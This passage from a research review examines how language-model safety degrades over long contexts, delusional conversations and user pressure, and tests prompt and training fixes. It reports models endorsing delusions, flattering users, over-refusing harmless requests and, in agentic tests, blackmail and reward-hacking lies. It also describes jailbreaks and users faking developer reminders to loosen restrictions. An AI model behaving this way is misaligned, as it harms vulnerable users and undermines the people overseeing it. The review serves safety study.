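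GPT-4.1-nano shows how lost ability can look like safety. Its score for completing harmful tasks fell to about a third of the original. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, or to 0.63 of its original level, and its performance on harmless tasks halved. If the two effects simply multiply, the harm score should fall to 0.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32 of its original level, which is close to what happened. On this rough estimate, lost ability contributed more to the fall than the extra refusals did. (The estimate is rough partly because refused tasks can still earn credit for steps the agent completed first.)

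The extra refusals may not be a sign of better safety either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them, and some models with strict safeguards refused harmless tasks too. Agents also sometimes used a tool at least once before refusing, and an agent that refuses late may already have done some harm. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but they became relatively more common with longer filler, especially for Grok.

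The kind of filler also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano performed best with unrelated fiction, then with related encyclopedia articles, then with random tokens, and worst with other tasks that it was supposed to ignore. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok degraded more slowly when the filler came before the task. In an ordinary chat, the history comes before the newest request and consists of coherent text, so the main experiment probably overstates the effect of length there. The experiment more closely resembles an agent receiving a task and then reading a long series of files.

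The study covers only four models, and it tested most of them through an outside service that may add its own safety filters. It is good evidence that refusal rates can become unstable at extreme lengths, but not that they generally fall.

### Documents related to the request

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests how safely models respond when asked to do something with a long document. (This is a different team from the Lu and colleagues who studied the assistant character.) The benchmark has 1,543 cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words. Crowd workers collected web pages on sensitive subjects and wrote instructions that could draw an unsafe reply, such as a request to summarise or rewrite the material for a bad purpose.

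All 16 models, which date from 2024 or earlier, had lower safety rates with the document than with the instruction alone. However, the scoring is stricter with a document, because a case counts as safe only if the model replies safely both when the instruction comes before the document and when it comes after. The instruction alone requires only one safe reply.

That difference would lower the score even if documents had no effect. If a model replies safely at rate s and the two replies are independent, it will be safe both times at a rate of s². The last column of the table gives this figure:

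| Model | Instruction alone | With document | Expected if the document had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The scoring rule could explain most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop, but not Llama's or Qwen's. Two replies to the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the last column probably overstates the problem.

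A follow-up experiment separated the effects of length and content almost as described above. Four models received 400 of the instructions, either alone or with random words, an unrelated document or the original document. The added texts were matched in length. Every model was least safe with the original document, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. Relevance made a large difference for the two GPT-4o models. The three kinds of text differed much less for the two Llama 3.1 models, so the presence of a long text seems to explain more of their drop in safety.

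Lu and colleagues then varied document length. They split 200 long documents into 100-word paragraphs, kept those most related to the sensitive subject, and added less related ones to make longer versions. The GPT-4o models' safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. The Llama models' safety kept falling as the text grew, even though the added paragraphs were less and less relevant.

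A relevant document may also make an unsafe reply easier to write. A model with little knowledge of a subject can't produce much dangerous content on its own, but it can rewrite harmful material from the document. The fall in safety would then partly reflect a gain in ability, whereas with random filler, ability fell.

### Requests that the model has to infer

Newer models are much better at refusing a plainly harmful request inside a long text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models with 100 harmful requests, either alone or surrounded by up to 64,000 tokens from unrelated books. In one condition the text stated the request outright. In three others the model had to infer the harmful aim. The table averages those three:

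| Model | Stated, no filler | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Implied, no filler | Implied, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 100% | 44% | 60% |
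| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Gemini 3 Flash accounts for about half of the small average fall on stated requests. For implied aims, nearly all of the average fall had happened by 16,000 tokens, when the rate was 43%. Even so, length lowered the rate less than ambiguity did. Leaving the aim implicit lowered it by 45 points before any filler was added, and the filler lowered it by another 13.

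These percentages are shares of replies that did not fully carry out the harmful aim, so a confused answer counts as safe. A model that becomes less capable on long inputs should therefore score higher, which might explain why Qwen3-Next-80B seemed to improve. To check whether length made the aim harder to work out, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B harmless versions of the same puzzles. It solved at least 95% of them even at 64,000 tokens, while its safety rate on the harmful ones fell to between 40% and 53%. The model could apparently still work out the request, but was less likely to refuse it when it was harmful.

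More reasoning before the answer improved safety, especially with long texts. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B's safety rate on implied aims was 12% with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. Without filler, the rates were 72%, 91% and 92%. High effort therefore offset much, but not all, of the drop in safety with longer texts.

### One delusional conversation at three lengths

In a conversation, unlike a document, the model appears to have written half the text. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same test messages after 0, 50 or 116 turns of a delusional conversation, so any change in the replies must come from the conversation history.

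GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and slightly more than half of that rise came in the first 50 turns, when it reached 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 with no history to 2.08 with the full history. GPT-5.2 Instant's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, consistent with the higher safety scores for both it and Claude Opus 4.5.

The replies suggest why the models diverged. The user believed that he lived in a computer simulation. With enough conversation history, Gemini still tried to prevent some dangerous actions, but it argued as if the delusion were true. For example, it urged him to keep taking his psychiatric medication because this would protect his ability to notice glitches in the simulation. Such advice fails as soon as the user decides that the model has misunderstood the simulation's rules.

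GPT-5.2 treated the same history as evidence that he was unwell, and quoted his earlier statements back to him as reasons for concern. Claude often stopped the conversation, admitted that the earlier replies had been a mistake and pointed him to other people. After all 116 turns, however, a few of Claude's replies accepted parts of the delusion to argue against a harmful conclusion. This may partly explain why its safety score slipped between 50 and 116 turns.

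The comparison uses only one history and 12 messages, with one reply to each message at each length. In a small check, Nicholls and colleagues generated five more replies in two cases and found them mostly consistent with the originals. One rater alone scored 135 of the 195 replies, although raters agreed well on those that several people scored.

The content also escalated as the conversation got longer. After 50 turns, the chatbot and the user shared a theory about the simulation. By turn 116, the chatbot had taken a name, claimed to be conscious and become the user's partner in collecting evidence. Nicholls and colleagues therefore don't attribute the changes to length alone. They expect that an equally long but ordinary conversation would do much less harm, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

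### Replaying real users' conversations

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval from the chat histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. They cut the histories into stretches of up to 20 messages. The tested model receives a stretch up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which a judge model checks for one of 16 behaviours. The test then moves to the user's next message, with the original chatbot's reply in the history instead of the tested model's, so the tested model's mistakes can't build on each other.

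The test of length, run only on GPT-5.4, added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch of conversation. Failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages.

The measure covers every reply in a stretch, and a good response to someone who has mentioned suicide doesn't have to repeat discouragement each time, so the result doesn't mean that 41% of the replies were dangerous. Without extra history, GPT-5.4 never encouraged or assisted self-harm in the replies tested for that behaviour. The rise is still worrying because the model intervened less often even though the final messages were drawn from the same conversations.

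Some of the rise could also come from differences between the conversations. A stretch near the start of a conversation can't have 350 messages before it, so Moore and colleagues left such stretches out of the longer conditions but kept them in the baseline. They repeated the analysis using the same stretches in every condition for delusional content and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm, where the full set has only 40 stretches from six people.

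A longer history from these users also contains more bad replies, which could teach the model to produce another through in-context learning. Moore and colleagues tried to separate this from length with a regression, a formula fitted to the data:

chance of the behaviour = a + d × (extra messages ÷ 100) + c × (share of earlier replies showing it ÷ 10 points)

Here d is the change for every 100 extra messages when the share of earlier replies with the same behaviour stays the same, and c is the change for every 10-point increase in that share. The estimate of d is about +4 percentage points for delusional behaviour, +6 for claims of affection or a special bond, and −4 for discouraging harm. For sycophancy and for helping with harm, d was not distinguishable from zero.

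At 4 points per 100 messages, discouragement would become about 14 points less common over 350 messages, slightly more than the observed fall for self-harm, one of the two behaviours in that category. Moore and colleagues conclude that conversation depth has an effect beyond that of the accumulated content.

The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the formula controls for the share of bad replies but not their number. Suppose half of the chatbot's earlier replies endorsed the delusion. Ten earlier replies would contain five examples, while 180 would contain 90. Because the share is the same, the formula attributes any resulting change to depth, even if the model is responding to the extra examples. The formula also doesn't control for what the user wrote. It shows that the share of earlier bad replies can't explain the whole effect, but it doesn't isolate length the way neutral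 filler would.

### Bigger, newer and more thoughtful models

The main DelusionEval test, which uses only the short stretches, compared a range of models. The table gives the share of replies that endorsed a delusion and the share that discouraged self-harm, each measured on conversations chosen for that behaviour:

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
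| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

Newer models were often better, but progress was not steady. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, while the later GPT-5.4 almost never did. Size helped even less consistently. GPT-5.4 mini did about as well as the full model, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 discouraged self-harm slightly more often than the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen3.5-9B's low rate of endorsement is less impressive because it also hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

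Reasoning made little difference here. High reasoning effort cut GPT-5.4's overall rate of delusional behaviour by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from a 5.5-point fall to a 0.4-point rise. One possible explanation is that extra reasoning can't help much if the model misclassifies what the user is doing. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.5-397B often classified the conversation as creative writing or role-play and concluded that continuing was within its safety rules.

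The judge agreed with people only moderately (about 78% accuracy), so small differences between models mean little. Moore and colleagues note in their summary that the test also leaves out the memory features that let some chatbots draw on earlier conversations, which could make the effective history much longer.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

GPT-5.2 Instant became safer with more conversation history in an experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, while its successor, GPT-5.4, became less safe in DelusionEval. The experiments' different baselines may partly explain this. Nicholls and colleagues started from a single message, which gives a model little evidence that the user is unwell, while DelusionEval's baseline already includes up to 20 messages. Early messages may mainly provide that evidence, while later ones may mainly add examples of bad replies for the model to imitate.

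Claude Opus 4.5's scores fit this account, since they rose over the first 50 turns and then slipped. GPT-5.2's scores fit less well, because they rose over the first 50 turns and then stayed about level. The studies also used different models, users and scoring methods, so the account remains a hypothesis. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety fell as a hostile user persisted, but it does not show that the accumulated context was the only cause.

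Raw length is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's decline in Nicholls and colleagues' test. The full conversation has about 30,000 tokens, whereas in the filler experiments the agents' performance had collapsed or begun to fall quickly at 100,000. But length can't be ruled out, because Fu and colleagues found that just 16,000 tokens of unrelated text weakened refusals when the model had to infer the danger, as a model talking to a deluded user usually must.

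A more direct test would place the same worrying message after a real delusional conversation, after a copy of that conversation with the chatbot's bad replies rewritten as good ones, and after an ordinary conversation of equal length. If rewriting the replies removed most of the degradation, the model's earlier mistakes would be the main cause, and a developer could do more by preventing the first few mistakes than by shortening the conversation.

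## Can instructions in the prompt stop the degradation?

Instructions in the prompt can remove some kinds of degradation, but their effects vary with the model, the wording and perhaps the language. The best results come from a prompt that makes the model consider the opposite of what the user suggests. Simply stating a rule is less reliable, and an instruction to act against the safety behaviour can make most models behave harmfully. At least one developer inserts reminders into long conversations, but there is little public evidence on whether they work.

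### What an instruction has to achieve

A developer can state a rule in the prompt, such as "do not flatter the user", or have the model reason before it replies, for instance about what it would say if the user held the opposite view. In a long conversation, the developer can also repeat a rule close to the newest message.

A higher score under pressure doesn't prove that an instruction reduces degradation, because the instruction may help just as much without pressure. The reduction in degradation is

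gain under pressure − gain without pressure

In this invented example, both instructions make the model safer:

| | Calm | Under pressure | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Instruction A | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Instruction B | 92% | 87% | 5 points |

Instruction A raises the scores with and without pressure by 5 points each, so the score still drops 20 points under pressure. Instruction B raises the score by 17 points under pressure and by 2 points without it, which reduces the drop to 5 points. A crisis service might still want instruction A if it had nothing better, since a higher score helps its users even if the drop remains.

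An instruction can also reduce the drop under pressure by making the baseline score worse. Answer-free confidence estimation partly did this by making two of three models underconfident on easy questions. The honesty instruction tested with MASK and the request for an independent judgment in SyPS both improved models' behaviour, but neither result shows how the instruction would work in a long conversation or with a distressed user.

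### Considering the opposite case

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured sycophancy with pairs of prompts that push in opposite directions. One prompt might ask whether video games make kids smarter and add "It is certainly the case." The other asks the same question and adds "It is certainly not the case." Neither remark contains any evidence, so a model that changes its answer is responding to the user's opinion. The score is

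S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user suggests yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user suggests no)

If a model says yes 60% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A score of 0 means that the remark makes no difference, and a negative score means that the model tends to contradict the user. An instruction that brings S to zero has therefore removed the effect of the pressure.

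Six models answered 500 items from each of three sets: moral conflicts, choices between two answers, and debate questions. Sycophancy generally rose as the user sounded more certain, and commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest effect. (Very high scores need care. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition because it never chose A when the user ruled it out, and the size of such a score depends on a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

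Bhalla and Gligorić then tried two fixes on the debate questions. The first was an instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. The second added ten worked examples to a similar instruction. In each example, the model identifies what the user suggests, considers how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, answers as if the user had expressed no view, and then gives a final answer.

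The plain instruction reduced sycophancy only partly in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and increased it in Llama 4 Scout. It helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is where the models needed it most. The worked examples did much better. These are the average scores at the highest level of certainty:

| Model | No fix | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
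| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

Llama 4 Scout originally said yes about 4.5 times as often when the user was certain of a yes as when the user was certain of a no. With the worked debate examples, the ratio fell to about 1.15. The same examples also reduced sycophancy in most models on the other two sets of questions.

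A model could score zero by ignoring everything the user says, so Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to evidence. With the worked examples but no evidence, it said yes about 42% of the time when the user suggested yes. Evidence for the claim raised that to 57–59%, and evidence against it lowered it to 28–32%.

It is less clear whether considering the opposite case helped. The worked examples also let the model write out five steps, whereas the plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning might have worked as well, but Bhalla and Gligorić did not test it separately.

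The examples may also have taught some models to disagree. At medium certainty, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from about 0 to −0.24. In all ten examples, the model's first answer contradicts the user, although the final answer agrees with the user in half of them. The method makes every prompt much longer. The tests covered only single questions with two possible answers.

### Checking for a delusion before replying

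*Lost in Delusion* paired each delusional user with an equally distressed user without delusions, so its tests of extra reasoning steps can show whether those steps remove the added harm that comes with the delusion.

Permanent safety instructions didn't clearly reduce agreement with delusions, since their effect could easily be due to chance. Checking for delusions and then writing advice did clearly reduce that agreement.

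That step may also have narrowed the gap in suggestions to get help. Without any fix, a delusion cut the odds of such a suggestion to 0.43 times the odds for distress alone. The check and advice multiplied this figure by an estimated 1.65:

0.43 × 1.65 ≈ 0.71

On this estimate, a delusion would still lower the odds by 29%, compared with 57% before. The improvement is uncertain, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

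The check requires an extra run of the model before every reply, which adds cost and delay, while permanent instructions don't. In preliminary tests, the added steps made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, which already had close to the best possible safety scores.

### The same instruction in 16 languages

An instruction that works in English may not work in other languages. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) simulated groups of ten agents in a residential facility where an authority figure became steadily more coercive. Some or all of the agents were instructed to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people.

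Fukui scored each group with an index of "collective pathology". It adds the share of messages containing private thoughts to the share containing sexual words, then subtracts the share containing protective words, with all three on a common scale. Higher scores are meant to be worse. The first study ran 15 simulations for each figure in this table:

| Agents given the instruction | English | Japanese |
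|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| All | −1.22 | 1.00 |

The index improved in English but got worse in Japanese as more agents received the instruction. The English effect was very large, but the 95% interval for the Japanese effect only just excluded zero. In a second study, with 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, the instruction helped as expected in eight languages and had no effect or did harm in the other eight. In a later study, it helped in English in all three model families tested, but whether it backfired in Japanese depended on the model.

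The index may also exaggerate the harm. When the authority figure tried to enforce silence late in the scenario, Japanese-speaking agents refused 52% of the time if none had the instruction and 74% if all had it. The instruction also increased protective speech in Japanese, so the worse score must come from more private thoughts or more sexual words. Counting words doesn't distinguish agents who take part in sexual coercion from agents who name it in order to object.

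Fukui argues that Japanese protective speech was ineffective because about 89% of it appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. Such appeals can leave a victim undefended. But the share in Japanese was almost the same with and without the instruction, so this difference between languages doesn't by itself explain why the instruction would make things worse.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the instruction was always in English or in the language of the conversation. If it was always in English, some of the reversal could come from mixing two languages. The study gives developers a good reason to test safety instructions in every language they support, but it is weak evidence that such instructions cause harm.

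### When the prompt asks for the opposite

HumaneBench tests how much a prompt can improve or worsen a model's behaviour. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, describes 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Building Humane Technology, the company behind the benchmark, judges replies against eight principles, including honesty, dignity and respect for the user's attention. Fifteen models answered with no added instruction, with an instruction to put these principles first, and with one to disregard them.

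All the models behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* describes an earlier version with 14 models, all of which scored above 0.5 by default. According to ForkLog, the scale runs from −1 to 1, and the protective instruction improved scores by an average of 16% in the 15-model version. The contrary instruction made 10 of the 15 models behave harmfully. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to protect users.

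The contrary instruction had a much larger effect than the protective one. If the 16% is relative to the default score, the average gain is at most about 0.14, because the maximum score is 1. A model that falls from above 0.5 to below zero loses more than 0.5. This difference is partly because high default scores leave little room for improvement.

No condition combined the two instructions, so HumaneBench doesn't show which one a model would follow if a prompt contained both. But whoever writes the system prompt can often override a model's trained behaviour, as both HumaneBench and Petrova and Burden's sales experiment show. A protective instruction therefore offers little security against a company that wants to remove it.

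Rumage reports that the contrary instruction was meant to imitate how a user's language or behaviour might steer a model, for example when a lonely person becomes dependent on it. It does this poorly, because a lonely person asks for company and doesn't tell the model to ignore their wellbeing. The 10 failures are better evidence about hostile system prompts than about emotional pressure.

### Reminders late in a long conversation

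Even by default, models in HumaneBench did badly at respecting users' attention. ForkLog reports that they encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation instead of suggesting a break. A system prompt could tell a model to suggest breaks, but it comes at the start of the context, so after hours of conversation thousands of words may separate it from the newest message.

The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own apps, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, describes a "long_conversation_reminder". Anthropic adds this text to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. Under the prompt, Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

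This may help, since two models in Hadeliya and colleagues' filler experiments degraded more slowly when the task came last. But a reminder leaves the earlier conversation in place, including any bad replies that the model might imitate. Anthropic's prompt comes with no figures on how well the reminder works.

A reminder can also make a model seem cold. Fitzgerald complains in *The Long Conversation Problem* that Anthropic's reminder turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic, and that users feel watched when they can see it happening. This is one critic's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) describes another unwelcome interruption, but even Anthropic was unsure of the cause, so it isn't evidence against the reminder.

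Other instructions in the same prompt could have similar drawbacks. One says that shorter replies are safer when a conversation "feels risky or off", which might encourage the kind of withdrawal that Judd and colleagues consider dangerous. Another tells Claude not to ask safety assessment questions when it suspects a crisis, which could rule out asking directly about suicide. To limit false alarms, the prompt also tells Claude that reasonable disagreement is not a sign of detachment from reality.

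Reminders also create a security problem, because users can add text to their own messages and claim it comes from Anthropic. The prompt therefore tells Claude to be cautious about such text if it conflicts with Claude's values, and says that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions.

Outsiders can see only part of Anthropic's current practice. According to a later version of its *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

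Researchers could still test the idea by writing their own reminder and using it through Claude's developer interface. They would send the model the same worrying message early and late in a conversation, with and without the reminder, and check whether the reminder helps more when the message comes late. Repeating this in long, ordinary conversations would show how often the reminder makes the model suspicious or cold towards people who are fine.

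## Can training stop the degradation?

Training can greatly reduce some kinds of degradation, but nobody has shown that any method removes it. The largest measured gains are against jailbreaks, but with those gains, models also refused more harmless requests. The evidence on distressed users and long conversations is thinner and comes mostly from developers' own tests. Some training makes degradation worse. Models trained to sound warmer make more mistakes, especially when the user is sad.

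### Teaching a model to ignore the pressure

A model that answers a plain question well may answer badly once the prompt also contains the user's opinion or a jailbreak. In consistency training, the model's own good answer becomes the target for the harder prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of this idea. The first trains the model's outputs:

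1. The model answers a plain prompt, such as a quiz question.
2. The researchers add pressure to the prompt, such as a remark that the user likes one of the wrong answers.
3. They train the model to give its original answer to the longer prompt.

The second version trains the model's activations. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces activations for every token. The plain and pressured prompts end with the same words, so the training can push the activations for those words closer together by reducing

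loss = average of ‖activations with pressure − activations without pressure‖²

over all the layers and shared tokens.

To test for sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and had the user suggest a wrong answer:

| Model | Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy with no suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 81.4% |
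| Gemma 3 27B | Outputs | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Activations | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Outputs | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |

More than half of the degradation remained in both models after training on outputs, even though the training and test questions used the same kind of remark. The baseline for the third column is a little below 100%, because a model sometimes picks the same wrong answer without any suggestion. Untrained Gemma gets 18.6% of the four-option questions wrong without a suggestion, so it would pick a random wrong option about 18.6 ÷ 3 = 6.2% of the time. Its baseline is therefore about 93.8%, and its degradation was about 26 points before training and 15 after. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 11 points before and 7 after.

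The results depend heavily on how the model is trained. Irpan and colleagues also tried a common method that rewards the good answer and penalises the bad one. Gemini became more sycophantic, avoiding 73% of wrong suggestions, down from 86%. Training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, cut its accuracy on the plain questions from 90% to 66%.

The results against jailbreaks were much stronger. For training, Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model refused when they were plain and answered when they came with a jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. They then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of harmful requests with jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful:

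| Training | Harmful requests answered, set 1 | Harmful requests answered, set 2 | Harmless requests answered, set 1 | Harmless requests answered, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Training on outputs blocked most of the jailbreaks, but Gemini then declined about a quarter of the harmless requests in the test. It would decline a smaller share in ordinary use, where few requests look as suspicious as these. Irpan and colleagues chose the training settings by a formula that weighs safety and helpfulness together, and some milder settings caused less over-refusal. They expect that adding harmless requests to the training would fix the problem, but did not test this.

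They conclude that training on activations had virtually no effect on harmless requests. For Gemini, though, the share answered in the first set fell by 8 points. (That set has only 86 requests, so the fall could be chance.)

The test included some jailbreaks from the training and some new ones, but the scores combine the two, so they don't show how well the training works against a jailbreak the model has never seen.

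Consistency training also assumes that the added text is irrelevant, which is true of a jailbreak but often false of a conversation with someone in crisis. If a user who has described giving away their belongings asks for help with a letter to their family, the earlier messages are the main reason for concern. A model trained to answer the request in isolation would ignore the kind of evidence that made GPT-5.2 Instant safer with more context. For long conversations, a developer would need a different training target, such as the reply the model would give if the user's messages stayed the same but the chatbot's earlier replies had been good.

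### Keeping a model near its usual character

Some methods change a model's activations while it runs, without retraining. Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from their assistant character in emotional conversations, and they tried to prevent this. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a pirate or a ghost, and averaged its activations across them. They then subtracted this average from the average for the model's normal replies, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis.

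A model's position on the axis is a single number, and a higher number means that it is closer to its normal character. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum:

new activations = old activations + max(minimum − position, 0) × axis

Suppose, for illustration, that the minimum is 10. The formula adds nothing if the position is 12, but if the position is 6, it adds 4 units along the axis, raising it to 10. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at roughly the typical position of normal replies. They applied this minimum in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

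Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and minimums and picked the best one using the same jailbreaks and performance tests, so the reduction would probably be smaller on new jailbreaks.

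The evidence on distressed users comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, without capping, Qwen promised to stay with an isolated user forever and missed a possible reference to suicide. With capping, it still offered support but encouraged the user to connect with other people. In another, capping stopped Qwen from agreeing with a user who believed they were pioneering a new kind of mind. These examples show that capping can help, but not how often it does or how a real user would have reacted to the better replies.

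Distance from the assistant character explains only part of the harm. In Qwen, the model's position while playing a character correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then answered harmful questions, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Capping could therefore interfere with some harmless role-play while missing harmful replies that the model gives in its normal voice.

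The minimum may also need to differ by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that minimums set with English text did not transfer to other languages in Qwen. If normal replies in a language sit below the English minimum, capping will alter them unnecessarily. If they sit far above it, a model could drift a long way before capping had any effect.

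### Steering activations towards honesty

Steering can also target a single behaviour. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, found an honest direction for each layer from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, much as Ren and colleagues had done. They then added these directions while the model answered MASK's pressure prompts, with the strength following a bell curve across the layers:

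strength = exp(−(layer − peak)² ÷ (2 × width²))

The strength is 1 at the peak layer, about 0.61 one width away and about 0.14 two widths away. The usual alternative is to steer at one layer only. The table gives honesty scores for three of the seven models:

| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
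| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |

Steering at one layer worked best for Mistral but made both Qwen models less honest. Bell-curve steering helped all three and raised Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score from 20.8% to 38.0%. The abstract says it beat both alternatives in six of the seven models, but the conclusion says it beat one-layer steering in five. These scores are much lower than those on MASK's leaderboard, probably because evasions don't count as honest here.

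Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on all of it, which probably inflates the steered scores a little. Their results also cover only honesty, so they don't show whether steering made the models worse at anything else. Even with steering, none of these models scored above 41%.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised its honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. The researchers had developed the method on their own scenarios, so MASK was a new test for it. The gains were largest when the model knew the fact or the prompt supplied it, and smaller for less familiar kinds of prompt, such as those about statistics.

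The effect of steering can also vary between situations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) steered a model away from a reward-hacking direction and counted lies in six scenarios, with 20 stories at each strength. At the strongest setting, lies fell from 35% to 10% in one scenario and from 45% to 25% in another, but rose from 70% to 90% in a scenario about a résumé. With only 20 stories, that rise could be chance, but steering had almost no consistent effect on the résumé scenario across all the strengths tested. Testing only the first scenario would have made the method seem much more reliable than it was.

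### Teaching a model its written rules

Safety training usually relies on examples of good replies, and a model may not work out the principle behind them. Developers can also train the model on the rules themselves. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns to recall its written safety rules and reason about how they apply before it answers. This should help most with ambiguous requests, since Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning made models better at refusing requests whose harmful aim they had to infer.

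Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) teach the rules earlier. Before the usual training on examples, they train the model on artificial documents that discuss its Model Spec, the developer's written description of how the model should behave. Two models given identical training on examples can then end up with different values if their documents discussed different specs. The documents therefore affect how a model generalises from the examples to situations they don't cover, such as a new kind of pressure.

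Li and colleagues used this method to substantially reduce agentic misalignment, in which an agent takes harmful actions of its own accord. In the best-known tests, agents in simulated workplaces resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of chats in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas reduced the rate of such behaviour to zero. The training contained only conversation, while the test required the model to use tools, so the gain carried over to a different kind of task. Training on documents about Claude's written principles, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, also helped, and the improvement lasted through later training.

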